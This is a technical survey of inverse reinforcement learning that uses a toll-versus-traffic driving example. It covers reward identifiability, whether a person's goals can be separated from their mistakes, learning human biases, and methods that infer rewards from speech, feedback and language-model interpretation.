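Their condition for two environments is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test of a matrix's rank. With n states, each environment has n unknown state values, and the two policies give linear equations in these 2n unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this system has rank 2n − 1, leaving one degree of freedom. The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions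 for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails when shaping the reward with different potentials in the two environments can produce the same new reward in both.

Some rewards remain undetermined however many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem in which part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the person does. A driver who hates rain and a driver who loves it choose the same routes if it rains equally on every route.

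This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where wind pushed them off course. After observing four agents under different winds, they learned nothing more about the reward from observing others. The reward was still not fully determined, but the one they recovered gave the right policy under a new wind pattern. They also prove that every reward that fits the old environments gives the right policy in a new one if and only if observing an agent in the new environment would not narrow down the reward further.

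A short list of features can also remove the ambiguity. In a simulation of firms' investment decisions with 400 states, observing two firms was not enough to determine an unrestricted reward. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the learner recovered it exactly. For the same reason, using a single weight per toll mile excludes the alternative reward in the table above, which assigns different values to the two toll miles. But the theorem requires the features to be linearly independent, and toll miles and busy miles on the old roads are not linearly independent.

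These results assume that the learner has each person's exact policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that with a limited number of demonstrations, passing the rank test is not enough to rule out a wrong reward. In the paper's example, an agent moves between a good state and a bad one. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment, and almost none in the second. The environments pass the rank test, but a reward with the opposite sign explains the behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, where an agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the wrong reward tends to leave it.

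A similar problem arises if tolls and traffic are almost perfectly confounded. Suppose route C has 2 toll miles but only 1.9 busy miles, and the driver dislikes only tolls. The demonstrations now determine both weights in principle, but estimating the weight on busy miles with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 250,000 trips. Given the sum of the weights, about 50 trips on which the driver chose between 2 toll miles and 2 busy miles would give the same standard error.

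Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ, not just whether they differ. They prove that if the environments are different enough and the reward explains both experts well enough, the reward will work in any other environment. With a single expert, their guarantee covers only small changes to the environment. A learner can also request demonstrations that address the unclear features, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026).

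### Goals or mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows how the driver turns a reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call the process that turns a reward into a policy a planner, which includes all of a person's skills, biases and errors. The learner sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

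Without further assumptions, the demonstrations are compatible with any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner also fits the demonstrations. The driver may dislike tolls and tend to choose the routes they prefer, or like tolls and tend to choose the routes they like least. In the formula, θ and β both change sign, so their product remains −0.834. The two explanations predict the same behaviour on every road network, so a new trip cannot distinguish them, although it could distinguish the effect of tolls from that of traffic.

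A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. They then consider three absurd explanations of a driver who always takes the same action in the same situation:

- The driver wants nothing and follows the observed policy regardless.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for every action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
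- The driver gets −1 for every action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of the three absurd explanations needs only a description of the policy and a few more lines of program. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The three absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. This argument depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

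They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One reason they give is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. An account of someone's errors therefore contains information that isn't in their behaviour.

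The main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, its reversed version would be about equally simple. A learner therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether to help a person reach a goal or avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot deduce from behaviour. MaxEnt IRL makes one by setting β to 1, which presumes that people tend to choose what they want. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share such assumptions, so their result does not show that inferring a person's reward is hopeless.

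### Learning a person's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few weak assumptions would be enough for a learner to discover people's biases from data, without a designer having to specify them. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A noisy-rational model gives no way to determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later.

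Researchers have tried assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is not enough by itself, because the reversed explanation, in which the person seeks the worst outcome under the opposite reward, also fits every task. They therefore tried two additions. In the first method, the learner is given the person's reward in some tasks. It trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning in those tasks, then uses the network to infer the reward in the others. The second method uses no known rewards and relies instead on the assumption that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

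The tests used grids of 14 by 14 squares and 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Six chose without noise: an optimal planner, two that gave too much weight to immediate rewards, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the true reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

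| Method | Average over all 12 | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Network that assumes noisy-rational choice | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 71.9 | 98.1 |

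Both learning methods did better on average than the two networks that assumed a fixed model. But the networks planned only approximately, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the resulting loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner reached 98.1%. The exact planner also did better than the first learning method with the five biased demonstrators that chose without noise. But the full results are more favourable to learning, because with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached only 8.7% and the first learning method reached 91.4%.

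The fifth row supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The learner without the near-optimal start inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids and tested how well each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions. This learner got 72% right, compared with 64% for the learner with the near-optimal start and 26% for the exact planner, whose inferred reward was almost perfect. High accuracy was difficult because several actions are often equally good, but the comparison shows that a learner can predict someone's actions in a changed setting and still be wrong about their goals.

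No people took part in these tests. Shah and colleagues also call it a very strong assumption that the demonstrator plans the same way across tasks, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. The first method also requires someone to tell the learner what the demonstrator wanted in 7,000 tasks, which the learner could not have worked out from the demonstrations alone.

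## Why speech carries no information in the fitted model

On the old roads, every toll mile is also a busy mile, so no number of trips can show whether the driver dislikes tolls or traffic. The driver could clear this up by saying "It's the tolls I hate," but MaxEnt IRL has no way to use that sentence.

The demonstrations enter the log-likelihood, θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ), only through their average feature counts, f̃. Two records with the same f̃ therefore give the same weights, even if they differ in other ways. A driver who took A five times and B five times gets the same weights as our driver, since both average 0.5 toll miles and 0.5 busy miles. A driver who made the same ten trips as our driver but complained about tolls on every one also gets the same weights.

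Ziebart and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their method doesn't need people to say anything. For example, they proposed using it to warn drivers about traffic ahead "without ever explicitly having to query the user". Not having to ask is convenient when the driver is busy, but the driver in our example is willing to talk.

To use the sentence, a designer has to put it somewhere in the model. To compare the ways of doing this, suppose the learner has two hypotheses. Under the toll hypothesis, the weights are −0.834 on toll miles and 0 on busy miles. Under the traffic hypothesis, these weights are swapped. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the ten trips don't change that because they are equally probable under both.

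### Speech as an action without features

The simplest approach is to treat speaking as one more action. Before each trip, the driver says "It's the tolls I hate", says "It's the traffic I hate", or says nothing. A trajectory now consists of one of these three options and a route. Speaking adds no miles of any kind, so the trajectory's reward is still the reward of its route. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable in MaxEnt IRL, which gives

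P(sentence, route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / (3Z)

The driver therefore complains about tolls with probability one third under both hypotheses. By Bayes' theorem, hearing the complaint leaves the learner at 50/50. The result would be the same with a thousand possible sentences.

The opportunity to speak can still change the weights. Suppose the driver can speak only to an attendant on the toll road, and can complain about tolls, complain about traffic or stay silent. Routes B and C then have three versions each, while route A has one. The extra versions distort the fit as duplicate routes do, and the sum of the two weights changes from −0.834 to −1.58. The change is the same whichever of the three options the driver chooses.

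### Speech with a feature of its own

The designer could instead add a feature that is 1 if the driver says "It's the tolls I hate" before a trip and 0 otherwise. Suppose the driver says it before eight of the ten trips. The weight on this feature has to make the model predict the same frequency:

exp(θ_say) / (1 + exp(θ_say)) = 0.8

The solution is θ_say = ln 4, or about 1.39. The weights on tolls and traffic still add up to −0.834, and the trips still do not determine how that sum divides between the two.

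The learner has now inferred that the driver likes saying the sentence. A planner that maximised this reward would accept an extra mile of busy toll road, which lowers the reward by 0.834, to let the driver say the sentence once more. If the driver said it before every trip, the weight would grow without limit.

This approach fails because the new feature depends only on what the driver does, while the truth of the sentence also depends on θ. The sentence is true under the toll hypothesis and false under the traffic hypothesis. MaxEnt IRL must be able to compute feature counts from a trajectory before estimating θ, so no such feature can record whether the driver is telling the truth.

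Researchers sometimes want to infer a reward for speaking. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of polite speech to phrases that language models chose. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake, and a speaker who privately rates it from one to five stars has to choose among eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The model treats this as a noisy-rational choice. The utility of a phrase is a weighted sum of how well it conveys the rating, how good it makes the listener feel, and what impression it gives of the speaker's balance between honesty and kindness, and the fit estimates the three weights.

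The researchers supplied the rating, so they did not have to infer the speaker's opinion of the cake from the phrase. One could use their model to infer it, because the model's first part connects the phrase to the rating. The driver's model does not connect the sentence to θ in this way.

### Speech translated into a route

"It's the tolls I hate" is also a recommendation. On the old roads it favours route A, so the learner could add a trip on A to the record. Average toll mileage then falls from 0.5 to 0.455, and the sum of the weights changes from −0.834 to −0.932, so the learner infers a stronger dislike of something about routes B and C. But average busy mileage falls by the same amount, and "It's the traffic I hate" would also be recorded as a trip on A. Because the two sentences produce identical records, the learner remains at 50/50.

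A more subtle translation would not help. Suppose the driver first picks a route to recommend, in the noisy-rational way, and then finds words that suit the route. The probability of a sentence u is

P(u | θ) = Σ P(u | τ) P(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over the routes. On the old roads, P(τ | θ) is the same under both hypotheses for every route. P(u | θ) must then be the same too, whatever rule connects the routes with the words.

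Translation does work if the driver speaks when choosing between a quiet toll road and a busy free one, as on the earlier trip. The complaint about tolls then translates into taking the busy road, which has a probability of 84% under the toll hypothesis and 16% under the traffic hypothesis, so the learner's belief in the toll hypothesis rises to 84%. However, the driver could have given the same evidence by taking the busy road without speaking.

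*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption behind this limit: "IRL assumes all information about the reward function is modulated by the trajectory." The paper finds the same assumption in two earlier studies that combined IRL with language, by MacGlashan and colleagues (2015) and Fu and colleagues (2019). Both recovered rewards from trajectories, then trained a model to connect those rewards with the commands that accompanied the trajectories. This can be enough for a command such as "go to the red door", which describes the goal completely.

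To learn from the driver's sentence, the model needs a direct link from the reward to the words, so that P(u | θ) differs between the hypotheses even when the routes do not. Suppose a driver who hates tolls says so 90% of the time, while a driver who hates traffic wrongly blames the tolls 20% of the time. One complaint about tolls then raises the probability that the driver hates tolls from 50% to 82%. The learner cannot get the 90% and 20% from the ten trips, so someone has to assume them or study how people talk. Lin and colleagues include a direct link from reward to words in their model of a speaker.

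### What a driver can say

The missing link matters beyond tolls and traffic. Lin and colleagues collected messages from people guiding an assistant to book flights. One wrote "anything but american", which rules out an airline regardless of the other options. Another wrote "i prefer delta if affordable and low layovers", which makes the preference for Delta depend on price and layovers.

Our driver might say, "I'll pay the toll if I'm late." The model has no feature for lateness, so it would combine the late trips with the others and infer a milder dislike of tolls. Or the driver might say, "Never take me past the school." If no route so far has passed the school, the count for that feature is zero in both the record and the model's predictions, so the gradient for its weight is zero and the weight stays at its initial value. The same happens with a ferry that has not opened yet, even if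 the driver already knows they would hate it.

People can also express doubt about their own preferences, as in "I think it's the tolls, but I've never driven on a quiet toll road." No choice of route can express this doubt. If an unsure driver tries different routes, the learner will treat the variety as noise or as a weak preference.

Trips convey some things better than speech does. Few people could say how many minutes of driving are as bad as one toll mile, but enough trips with different times and tolls would reveal it. Lin and colleagues expect actions to be more useful than words for exact trade-offs like this.

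### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

Researchers now apply IRL to the text that language models produce by treating writing as a series of actions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so a complete answer is a trajectory. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) also describe writing as a decision process, with known transitions and a missing reward.

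*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a method close to MaxEnt IRL to an expert's solutions to maths and coding problems. The method uses the same exponential form and gradient, and estimates Z by importance sampling from the language model being trained.

In such methods, the reward is for writing a text. If the driver's sentence, "It's the tolls I hate", were one of the demonstrations, the learner would raise the reward for writing it. A language model trained on this reward would be more likely to write the sentence, but no better at planning a route for the driver. The result is the same as when the designer gave the sentence its own feature. Similarly, if an expert's solution includes the words "I'm not sure about this step", the gradient update trains the learner to imitate them like the rest of the text, but does not make it less confident in the step.

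Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare these learned rewards with, so they measured how well the learned reward of a text agreed with its score on the task. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries (scored by one measure of word overlap), 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths answers. Rewards from ordinary next-token training had correlations close to zero. The learned reward captures part of what makes a text a good summary or translation, but these tests did not measure whether it reflects what a writer says about their own wishes.

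Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a short list of features, as the Pittsburgh study did. They describe each response by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and the length. They then train a classifier to tell the demonstrated responses from the model's own, and use the classifier's output as the reward.

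A model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations won 79.0% of comparisons with the original model, excluding ties, and further training with the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. Another language model judged the comparisons, and GPT-5.1 had written the demonstrations, so the result is only indirect evidence about what people want. The reward depends only on the eight numbers, so a response saying its writer hates tolls and one saying its writer hates traffic receive the same reward if their eight numbers are equal.

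Sun and van der Schaar also count reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of IRL. A person chooses between two responses to the same prompt, and the learner fits rewards to these choices with the noisy-rational model. If the preferred response is both shorter and more polite, length and politeness are confounded, just as tolls and traffic are. Even if the person adds, "I chose it because it was shorter", the learner uses only the choice.

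Language can also appear in the learned reward function instead of the evidence. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward function as a program that people can read and check, but it still works from expert trajectories.

### Using a sentence to select features

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, come closest to treating a sentence as testimony about the reward. They start from a version of MaxEnt IRL in which the reward depends on a sentence ℓ that accompanies the demonstration:

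P(τ | ℓ) ∝ exp(R(τ | ℓ))

This formula gives the probability of a trajectory given the sentence, but not the probability of the sentence given what the person wants. The learner can learn what the words mean only from the trajectories that accompany them. If all the drivers in the training data used the old roads, those who blamed tolls and those who blamed traffic would drive the same way, and the learner would find no difference between the two sentences. To distinguish them, it would need data from roads that have tolls without traffic or traffic without tolls.

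Hwang and colleagues therefore also give the sentence to a language model, GPT-4o, along with a description of the scene, and ask it which parts of the state matter. During training, they make random changes to the parts that GPT-4o labels irrelevant and penalise the learner if its reward changes.

For "It's the tolls I hate", the irrelevant part would be the busy miles. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to the busy mileage changes the reward by half the size of θ_busy on average, so the penalty is proportional to that size. The trips determine only the sum of the two weights, but the sentence resolves this confounding because the learner can set θ_busy to 0 and θ_toll to −0.834, which avoids the penalty and fits the trips just as well.

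The information comes from GPT-4o's interpretation of English, to which the MaxEnt formula contributes nothing. The method also does not estimate how reliable the speaker is. The trips on the old roads can provide no evidence against the sentence, so even a very small penalty assigns the whole dislike to tolls. If the driver was wrong about their own motives, or GPT-4o misunderstood the driver, the trips would not correct the error.

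Hwang and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug near a person, a table and a laptop. In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times less data than one that used the sentence only in the formula above. This is good evidence that a sentence can replace many demonstrations, but the researchers generated the sentences from the true preferences, so the simulated speakers were never mistaken about what they wanted.

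With clear instructions, 79% of the parts that GPT-4o selected were relevant, but with vague commands such as "Stay away", only 53% were. Using another language model, GPT-5, to compare the demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the person wanted to avoid raised this figure to 71%. But if the demonstration avoids several objects at once, it doesn't show which one the person meant, so GPT-5 has to return every possible reading.

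## Models that learn the reward from speech

One could argue that the exponential form itself is sound despite these failures. A designer could keep it and give each sentence the reward of the routes it asks for. In the model, the driver would then choose among sentences in the same noisy-rational way as among routes.

### Choosing words for where they lead

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, develop this idea for many kinds of evidence about a reward. They treat what a person does or says as a choice c from a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done or said instead. A grounding function ψ translates each option into the trajectories it stands for. If R(ψ(c)) is the average reward of those trajectories, the probability of the choice is

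P(c | R) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C.

For a demonstration, the choice set is all trajectories and each one stands for itself, which gives back the MaxEnt formula. When a person compares two trajectories, the choice set has two members and the formula becomes

P(τ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits this model to choices between two responses. Deciding whether to switch a robot off is also a choice between two options. Switching it off stands for the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it on stands for the robot continuing as planned.

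Jeon and colleagues illustrate language with a robot that must cross a small grid with a rug on it. The instruction "Avoid the rug" stands for all paths from the start to the goal that stay off the rug, all equally likely. The learner compares the average reward of these paths with the average for every other instruction the person could have given.

This comparison lets the learner draw conclusions from what the person did not say. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatic.

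Suppose our driver can say "avoid tolls", which means route A, "anything but C", which means A or B with equal probability, or "take C". With a weight of −0.834 per toll mile, the driver says "anything but C" 36% of the time. With a weight of −5, the driver says it 8% of the time, because someone who dislikes tolls that much would usually say "avoid tolls". If the two weights start out equally likely, the statement "anything but C" raises the probability of −0.834 to 82%.

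On the old roads, the formula has the same limitation as translating speech into routes. "Avoid tolls" and "avoid traffic" both stand for route A, so hearing either one leaves the learner's belief at 50%.

On the new trip, one road has 2 toll miles and the other has 2 busy miles, so the two sentences stand for different roads. With β = 1, hearing "avoid tolls" raises the learner's belief in the toll hypothesis from 50% to 84%, the same increase as seeing the person take the busy road.

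A learner that estimates weights, instead of comparing two hypotheses, also needs a prior or a penalty to limit the weights. The ten old trips fix the sum of the two weights, and the probability of the sentence depends only on their difference. The likelihood keeps rising as the weight on tolls falls and the weight on traffic rises, so one sentence gives no finite estimate without that limit.

The result also depends on the choice set. If the driver's app accepts only "avoid tolls" and "any route", a driver who hates traffic has no good way to say so. The learner's belief should then rise only to 70%, but a learner that wrongly assumed "avoid traffic" was available would still reach 84%. Jeon and colleagues mention that with any implicit choice set, the learner does not observe the options and may get them wrong.

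### Speakers who want to inform

Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out more than the literal meaning of words. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps, where u is an utterance and w is the state of the world:

L₀(w | u) ∝ 1 if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

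S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β U(u, w))

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) P(w)

L₀ is a literal listener who only rules out states in which the utterance is false. S₁ is a speaker who prefers utterances of high utility U. L₁ is a pragmatic listener who uses Bayes' theorem to infer which state would have led the speaker to choose the utterance.

The speaker's utility is usually the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true state. Suppose Alice says, "I ate some of the cookies." This is also true if she ate all of them, so a literal listener who considers "not all" and "all" equally likely stays at 50%. But if she had eaten them all, "I ate all of the cookies" would have been more informative. With β = 1, she would say "some" only a third of the time if she had eaten them all, so the pragmatic listener gives "not all" a probability of 75%.

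The equivalence with reward-rational choice therefore depends on what the speaker wants. The speaker in Jeon and colleagues' model wants a good route, while the speaker in the rational speech acts model usually wants the listener to have a true belief.

On the old roads, this difference determines whether the learner can learn from "It's the tolls I hate". Suppose the literal listener gives any such sentence a 90% chance of being true. An informative driver who hates tolls then blames the tolls 90% of the time, and one who hates traffic does so 10% of the time. The learner's belief in the toll hypothesis rises to 90%, even though blaming the traffic would lead to the same route.

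So a model can keep the exponential form and still learn from speech on the old roads. But U now depends on whether the sentence is true, so it is no longer a weighted sum of features that the learner can count in advance. The designer has to specify what the sentences mean and assume that the driver wants to inform.

### Speakers who think ahead

Sumers and colleagues also consider a speaker who wants good results but cares about more than the present choice. If the listener will make H choices after hearing an utterance, its utility is

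U = (1/H) × (present reward) + (1 − 1/H) × (average future reward)

H is called the horizon. Suppose our driver is on the old roads and expects an assistant to follow the sentence "avoid tolls" on this trip and on later ones, which all resemble the new trip. The table gives the learner's belief in the toll hypothesis after the driver says this, with β = 1.

| Trips the driver has in mind (H) | Belief in the toll hypothesis |
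|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 78% |
| Very many | 84% |

The sentence becomes informative because the driver chose it partly for roads where tolls and traffic occur separately. But the learner has to know how far ahead the driver was thinking. If the driver was thinking only of the present trip, a learner that assumes a horizon of four will move to 78% for no good reason.

Sumers and colleagues tested the idea in a game in which participants advised tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value depended on its colour and pattern. For each tourist, participants could give either an instruction naming a mushroom to pick or a description giving the value of one feature, such as "spotted: +1". They could see the tourist's current patch of mushrooms and knew how many unknown patches would follow. After exclusions, the data contained 2,772 messages from 99 participants.

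Almost all participants used both kinds of message. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit more patches. This agrees with the model, because an instruction is useless if the mushroom it names is missing from the next patch.

The researchers then measured how much reward different listeners would earn in future patches after one message. A literal listener earned 0.79 on average, and one that knew the intended horizon earned 0.93. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that inferred the horizon together with the reward earned the most, 0.94. It slightly outperformed the listener that knew the intended horizon because people did not follow the theory exactly.

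Participants were also more truthful than the model, which should help a learner. A speaker who cares only about results may exaggerate, for example by saying that a feature worth +1 is worth +2 so that the tourist takes more notice of it. Participants regularly preferred the true value even when it would lead to a lower reward. However, they chose their messages from menus with fixed meanings, so the experiment did not test whether a machine can understand ordinary sentences.

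### Booking flights

Lin and colleagues worked with free text. Their speaker wants to get the right action now and also to describe the reward. The probability of an utterance u is

P(u | θ) = α P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ)

In the action part, the speaker picks a trajectory and then finds words for it, which is the same translation through routes that failed on the old roads. The reward part links the words directly to the reward. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part contributes.

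The action part gives the driver's complaint about tolls on the old roads a probability of 50% under both hypotheses. For the reward part, we can use the earlier figures of 90% if the driver hates tolls and 20% if the driver hates traffic. With α = 0.5, the complaint has a probability of 70% under the toll hypothesis and 35% under the traffic hypothesis, so the learner's belief that the driver hates tolls rises to 67%. The reward part alone would raise it to 82%.

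When a learner compares two hypotheses, the mixture never gives stronger evidence than the better of its two parts. It can still help because the parts may give evidence about different preferences. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the user's words gave evidence about price and stops, while the flight the user wanted suggested a preference for late arrivals, which the user had not mentioned.

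They collected their data in a two-player game. One player, the "user", received a reward function that the other, the "assistant", could not see. It had eight weights for features such as airline and price. In the first round, both players saw three flights, and the user described the best one. In up to five more rounds with new flights, the assistant could either guess which flight the user would prefer or ask for another description. The players earned more if the assistant guessed correctly without asking, so the user had a reason to give descriptions that would also help in later rounds. The data contain 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

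Lin and colleagues trained one neural network to connect utterances with flights and another to connect them with rewards. They then tested how often they could use the inferred reward to pick the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three flights. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Learner | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Action part only | 52.8% |
| Reward part only | 57.8% |
| Both parts, α = 0.5 | 59.1% |
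| Better single part in each round, chosen by an oracle | 62.9% |

The 6.3-percentage-point advantage over the action part is good evidence that people's words contain information about their rewards beyond the choice they ask for. Adding the action part to the reward part gains only 1.3 points, though this gain is also statistically significant. For comparison, a learner that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would score 60.2%.

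The oracle is given the part that will do better in each round, which a real learner can't know in advance. Its score shows that the fixed mixture wastes some information. Lin and colleagues explain that the right balance is hard to find because a user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may mention the airline only to identify a flight.

The value of the two parts also changed during a game. Direct descriptions helped most when the learner had heard little, because people tend to mention the features they care about most. People then kept mentioning the same features, while each new flight they asked for gave some information about all eight.

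Part of the remaining error came from the network that matched utterances to flights, which identified the right flight only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds it got wrong, the combined learner's lead over the reward part alone grew to 6 points after six utterances.

The test used the 91 highest-scoring games, so the results may be better than they would be for typical pairs. The researchers also assigned players the preferences they described, as explicit weights, so players did not have to work out what they wanted, which is often the hardest part of describing a real preference.

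### Praise, criticism and advice

People also comment on what a machine has already done. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that accepts such comments without requiring them to take a particular form. It extracts two things from each comment: a number ζ for how positive or negative the comment is, and a list f of the features the comment is about. It then assumes that

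ζ = θ · f + random error

and estimates the weights θ by linear regression.

The list f depends on the type of comment. "Good job" is about what the learner just did, so f contains the feature counts of its last trajectory. "Top left would have been better" is about an alternative, so f contains the counts for that alternative. "Yellow is bad" names a feature directly.

Suppose an assistant has just taken route C, and the driver makes a comment with a sentiment of −10. If the comment is "Terrible route", it applies equally to toll miles and busy miles. With the researchers' settings, both weights move from 0 to about −9.6 on the scale of their game. If the comment is "Tolls are terrible", the weight on tolls moves to −9.8 and the weight on traffic stays at 0. A description can therefore separate the two features on the old roads, which praise and criticism cannot do.

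Sumers and colleagues collected comments by pairing 208 people for a game with ten levels. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent advice by chat after each level. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34% and mentions of an alternative in 6%. Teachers described the valuable objects early on and moved towards praise as the learner improved.

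The researchers then paired each of 148 new participants with one of three artificial learners. The "literal" learner used the regression as described. The "pragmatic" learner also counted comments with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as positive, and features the teacher did not mention as undesirable. The third was a neural network trained on the human games. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the highest possible score.

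| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner almost matched the human learners, who also saw the score after each level. Its rules suited a game in which many teachers named the objects worth collecting. If a driver complained that "Tolls are terrible", the second rule would also lower the weight on traffic, because the driver had not mentioned it.

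The neural network often misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. People complaining about a road would give it many of them.

### Language models as interpreters

The feedback learner relied on hand-made lists of synonyms for colours and shapes. Making such lists for everything a driver might say would be impractical. Recent methods use large language models to interpret what people say.

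In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues penalize rewards that depend on irrelevant parts of a scene. They compared this penalty with deleting those parts. With perfect labels of which parts were relevant, both methods beat a learner that used the sentence only as an additional input. With GPT-4o's labels, deletion did poorly because the learner could not recover a relevant part that had been wrongly deleted. The penalty leaves the part in place, so the demonstrations can outweigh the mistake if they show that the part matters.

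For ambiguous commands such as "Stay away" or "Table", GPT-5 generated only 1.12 readings on average, and these included the intended meaning in 76.4% of cases. In the other cases, about a quarter of the total, the learner continued with only wrong readings.

For a test on a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose a trajectory, then measured how far that trajectory's true reward fell short of the best available. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's labels than for the learner that used the sentence only as an input. Perfect labels made it 59.4% smaller, so errors in interpretation reduced the benefit.

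In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o a description of a task and of the behaviour someone wants, and GPT-4o writes the reward function as a program, without any demonstrations. An agent then learns to maximise that reward along with a separate reward for completing the task.

Qian and colleagues are particularly interested in instructions that depend on earlier events. A driver might say, "If I've just paid a toll, keep me off toll roads for the next trip." A reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot express this unless the state includes a record of the last trip. The researchers therefore ask for two programs. One rewards the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other rewards individual actions, given the present subtask.

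They tested this in three simulated settings. In the first, a rescue agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid dangerous areas while carrying them. In the second, a household agent had to alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool when handling eggs. In the third, a cooking agent had to chop vegetables in a given order. The table shows how many of the resulting agents achieved the highest possible combined score for the task and the instructions.

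| Setting | Task reward only | One program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Cooking | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

For the two language-based methods, these percentages include only the agents that completed the task. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each configuration, and some failed before this stage, so the samples are small. The two methods also received different prompts, which may account for part of the difference in their results. The prompts for two programs separated instructions about subtasks from those about actions, while the prompt for one program combined them.

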